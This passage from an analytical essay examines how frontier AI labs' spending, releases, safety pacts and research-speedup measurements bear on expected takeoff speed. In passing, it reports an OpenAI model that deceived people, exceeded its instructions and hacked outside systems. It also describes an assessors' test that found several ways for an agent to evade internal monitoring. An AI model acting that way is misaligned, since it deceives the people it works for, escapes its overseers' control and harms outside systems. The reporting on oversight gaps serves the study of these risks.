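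The cost of this decision depends on whether OpenAI lost sales or research time. OpenAI's revenue is about $3.3 billion a month, so if the new model would have raised it by 10 per cent, a month without the model cost about $330 million. A month's delay in research would cost a lab in a decisive race far more. In Gan's baseline it costs 2.75 per cent of the lab's expected payoff, or about $38 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But shelving a release need not delay research, because the lab can keep developing the next model. An AI that deceives people and exceeds its instructions would also have been a poor research assistant. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI would give up some revenue for safety or for its reputation, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI expects a decisive race.

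OpenAI's reputation needed help. According to Basu, the day after the report about GPT-6.1, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Both labs have also let in outside assessors. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

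Assessors can embarrass a lab, as when METR reported in October that there were gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. Two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, had tested the monitoring system for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Assessors could also learn valuable methods, so a lab that planned to win in secret would be unlikely to invite them.

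The presence of outside assessors makes the labs' offers to pause somewhat more credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms find it harder to hold back when they cannot see each other's progress. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up gave rivals an outside measure of its pace. A lab that never meant to join a common pause would have less reason to allow such an assessment, although it might still want one to reassure customers and regulators. Having assessors at two American companies falls far short of the verified agreement across several countries that Anthropic's offer requires.

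Individuals have made some of the clearest sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later said it would not take them back. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, left a month later and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions.

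These resignations are good evidence that some insiders took the dangers seriously, but weaker evidence about whether labs expect self-improving AI to decide the race. Leike complained that his lab prioritized products, which would be odd for a lab that thought only research mattered. He then joined Anthropic, so he was evidently still willing to work for a company in the race.

### The White House Accord

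On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding".

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will then examine the results, and an independent board committee will oversee them. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), as did Amodei. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own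 oversight.

The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan finds that it would leave their speed unchanged in the racing model. Each lab would still accept a month's delay only if the delay lowered the hazard about 33 times as much as the industry would require under a common rule. The audits don't change what a lab gains by finishing first or how much of the danger that lab causes.

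The audits might still lead labs to do more or better safety research. In the model, this research lowers the risk, but labs respond by moving faster.

| Case, with three labs | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, baseline | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| One lab cuts its research share to 0.06% | 35% at each of its two rivals | 57% |
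| Racing, every lab puts 25% of compute into safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

If more productive safety research did not make labs speed up, the risk in the second row would fall to 63 per cent instead of 66. In the model, when every lab puts a quarter of its compute into safety, the rest all goes to research and none is left for customers. No real lab could afford that, so the model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. The model also does not measure how well the monitoring works. An audit that caught one dangerous AI system in time could reduce the risk by far more than the table suggests, even if every lab kept racing.

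The companies wrote that turning the four layers into law "may make sense" eventually. This would make the layers binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published all their findings about capabilities immediately, because no lab could then get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. In practice, labs would be tempted to withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

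Signing the accord is therefore very weak evidence of what any of the six companies believes. A lab that expected a decisive race could sign without slowing down, and so could a company like Nvidia, which profits from selling chips to all the competitors. A limit on research shares would require them to give up much more, and they might not be free to agree on one among themselves. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

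## What the behaviour implies about expected takeoff speed

Most of what the labs do is weak evidence when taken one action at a time, so an observer has to combine several weak clues. Bayes' rule gives the method. If the observer gives each belief *B* a probability P(*B*) before seeing an action *A*, the probability afterwards is

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* | *B*) / Σ P(*B*′) × P(*A* | *B*′)

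where the sum runs over all the beliefs, and P(*A* | *B*) is the chance that a lab with belief *B* would take that action.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to expect a fast takeoff with one winner, a fast takeoff with several winners or a slow takeoff. The lab then takes three actions, all of which Anthropic has taken. The table uses invented percentages to show how likely each action might be under each belief.

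| Action | Fast, one winner | Fast, several winners | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders only as much compute as it could survive paying for if takeoff came late | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Sells its best model within a few months | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Offers customers discounts for multi-year contracts | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All three, if they are independent | 3.6% | 25.2% | 44.8% |

Because the three beliefs started out equally likely, the observer can divide each number in the last row by their total, 73.6, to get the new probabilities. The chance that the lab expects one winner falls from 33 to 5 per cent, and the chance that it expects a fast takeoff of either kind falls from 67 to 39 per cent.

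That calculation is too confident, because a shortage of money could cause all three actions. A lab with little cash can't order more compute, needs the income from its best model and wants signed contracts to show its lenders. Suppose that a lab, whatever it believes, has a 20 per cent chance of being so short of money that it does all three. Otherwise it acts on its beliefs, and the overall probability of each action stays the same as in the table. For example, a lab that expects one winner still orders cautiously 30 per cent of the time. Lack of money accounts for 20 of those 30 points. The other 10 come from the 80 per cent of cases in which the lab is free to choose, so it orders cautiously in 12.5 per cent of those cases.

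For that lab, the probability of taking all three actions rises from 3.6 to 20.3 per cent. The observer should then assign one winner a probability of 20 per cent instead of 5. If the observer knew that the lab was short of money, the three actions would provide no evidence, and the probability of each belief would return to one third.

Anthropic has also put a lot of compute into research, which is evidence for a fast takeoff. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Suppose the chance of a lab spending this way is 80 per cent if it expects one winner, 60 per cent if it expects several and 40 per cent if it expects a slow takeoff. These assumptions give the following results.

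| What the observer takes into account | Fast, one winner | Fast, several winners | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three actions, counted separately | 5% | 34% | 61% |
| Three actions that may share a cause | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| The same, plus research spending, all counted separately | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| The same, plus research spending, with the shared cause for the first three | 30% | 35% | 35% |

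In the last row, the observer has seen four actions, and the observer's estimate is almost back to where it started. This row assumes that a shortage of money would not affect research spending. It probably would, since a lab short of money would struggle to do so much research, and the estimate would then be closer to the one in the row above.

Anthropic has large cash reserves, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for its recent choices, but competition for customers could have a similar effect. Claims and spending can also share a cause. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms making the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so an observer should not treat the spending as independent confirmation of the forecasts.

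### Testing the rival explanations

Uncertainty about dates is a good explanation for cautious orders, because even full-time forecasters keep changing their minds. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a takeoff during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

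A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so no lab could have matched its orders to forecasts that changed so quickly. But uncertainty about dates doesn't explain why Google sells chips to Anthropic.

Slow revenue was a reasonable concern when Amodei raised it in February, but it explains less of Anthropic's caution now. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If it grew by 47 per cent in the fourth, it would reach $100 billion, the figure Amodei got by assuming tenfold growth. Yet Anthropic's compute contracts still average only about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. If slow revenue had been the main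 reason for caution, the company's compute orders should have grown much more by now.

Fear of bankruptcy could explain this, since it can reduce the size of an order as much as fear of losing the race increases it. This explanation fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Alphabet, which can lose tens of billions of dollars without going bankrupt.

Disagreement within a company is most plausible at Google, whose cloud business sells chips that its AI lab could use. Researchers can also disagree about the same data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the confidential evidence.

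At least once, Anthropic made a weaker claim in public than in private, the opposite of what we would expect if labs were mainly promoting themselves to investors. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

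A risk report is weak evidence of whether a company is promoting itself, however, because the company may want to seem safe there. Anthropic was bolder when it was selling shares. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic's video for investors described how its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Promotion may well explain which examples Anthropic chose and when it used them, but it is a poor explanation for the claimed speed-up itself, because METR examined confidential data and reached a similar figure.

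The belief that AI will progress fast but no lab will gain a lasting lead explains more of the labs' behaviour than the alternatives do. It fits heavy research spending, early sales of the best models, chip sales to rivals and compute contracts that would not bankrupt a lab. Amodei also says he believes this. But it would fit almost any behaviour short of the extremes, which makes it a weaker explanation.

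The labs' recent disclosures are mixed evidence that they expect a fast takeoff. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published data on how OpenAI's models had improved. He admitted that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published a similar curve 12 days later. But it also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

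The labs' future behaviour could help to tell the explanations apart.

| Main reason for the gap between words and actions | What the lab should do next |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about dates | Order more compute for early delivery as forecasts settle |
| Slow revenue | Raise orders in step with revenue |
| Fear of bankruptcy | Raise orders after a share sale, even if revenue forecasts stay the same |
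| Disagreement inside the company | Use different takeoff dates in its research and financial plans |
| Promotion to investors | Make weaker claims to evaluators than to investors |
| Belief in speed without a lasting lead | Keep selling its best models promptly as research speeds up |

Anthropic's next orders will be a good test of whether fear of bankruptcy has made it cautious. The share sale added $81 billion to the $131 billion it already had. If it remains just as cautious with that much cash, bankruptcy was probably not its main worry.

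### What the labs measure

The labs can measure how much AI speeds up their own work, so their beliefs should depend partly on what they find. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

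The increase in code may still reflect a large gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. To illustrate, if a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output.

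Neither of Anthropic's figures measures how fast its models are improving. METR studied this directly, but its estimate that the pace of progress had doubled is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other labs' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

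Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models Anthropic has not released. Outsiders could therefore easily have missed it. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If research effort is the square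 root of the product of labour and experiment compute, tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra estimates that the gain in labour initially had to be fourfold to ninefold. It may now need to be about tenfold, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain from internal models. The closeness of these figures is encouraging, but staff may be overestimating again, and the calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments.

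In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, based on the steady rise of an internal capability index. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Kavukcuoglu's later praise for self-improvement does not necessarily contradict this. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability Advancements* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he was explaining the lab's better position against its competitors, so he may have meant only that self-improvement helped it catch up.

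### OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining

OpenAI's data cover only pretraining, where researchers measure progress by a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

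AI research assistants are only one possible cause of the sudden change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, it makes sense to average the recent gains over the years of delay as well. From February 2024 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. A backlog of human research could therefore explain much of the change.

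The measure may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI's models improved greatly between the two. Most of that progress came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not include reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

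Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Accelerations can also come from a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to the months when labs began training models to reason at length before answering. One of its four measures, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

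Anthropic's measurements give it more reason to expect a fast takeoff than its compute contracts suggest. Google DeepMind's October findings fit Google's willingness to sell chips to rivals. OpenAI dropped its side projects about a month after its pretraining began to improve quickly, but its executives said they did so in response to competition.

Even a confirmed doubling would be better evidence of when takeoff will start than of how long it will last. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the self-improvement loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now considers the first step much stronger than he used to. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later. He therefore expects AI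 to automate research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### Outside forecasts

The AI Futures Project estimates that takeoff would last about 18 months at full speed. That is long enough for several labs to take part, but it could still leave a large gap between them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the equations for such a takeoff, in which most of the progress comes near the end. If a rival follows the same path as the leader but starts one month later, it has covered about 75 per cent of the capability scale when the leader finishes. A rival four months behind has covered 41 per cent, and one eight months behind 21 per cent.

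The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The gap between the leading American labs may be much smaller. So two labs that both expect an 18-month takeoff could disagree about how many winners there will be just because one thinks its rivals are a month behind and the other thinks six months.

The project's November update implies that takeoff may be shorter. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would end the takeoff period. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still treated automated coding, which marks the start of that period, as a future event. If AI surpasses top experts by December 2027, takeoff will have lasted less than 17 months.

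Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 panel gave even later dates. Its members forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment.

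The panel's dates may be too late. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts in the institute's 2025 survey gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. Mathematics may be a special case, though, because proofs are unusually easy to check. The panel's dates don't rule out a fast takeoff, since one that started in the 2040s could be over within a year.

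### The range of takeoff speeds

The labs' behaviour is consistent with expecting takeoff to last anywhere from about a year to more than a decade. It is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that takeoff will begin in 2027, last a few months and leave one winner. A lab that believed this would have little use for customer contracts that run to 2029, and its parent company would be foolish to sell chips to a rival. But both decisions could make sense even if the lab expected takeoff to last only a few months, provided it expected several winners or saw a fair chance that takeoff would come late.

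The way labs divide their compute does not give a more precise answer. In Gan's racing model, labs would not settle on giving half their compute to research if takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, but the model leaves out the customer revenue that real labs need. The division also sets no clear limit on how long takeoff could last, because a company that expected ten years of steady progress would still spend heavily on research to avoid losing customers when its models fell behind.

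The worked example illustrates how little this behaviour should change an observer's mind. If we allow for the possibility that the first three actions share a cause, they reduce the odds that the lab expects a fast takeoff by about 45 per cent. An observer who had put the probability at 90 per cent would lower it to 83 per cent, and one who had put it at 20 per cent would lower it to 12 per cent. The evidence from research spending would then cancel most of that change.

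The labs could narrow the range of likely takeoff speeds much further by publishing how much their algorithms improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks them to do this because some improvements help only in very large training runs. A lab that depends on such improvements will need more and more compute to keep accelerating, no matter how many automated researchers it has.
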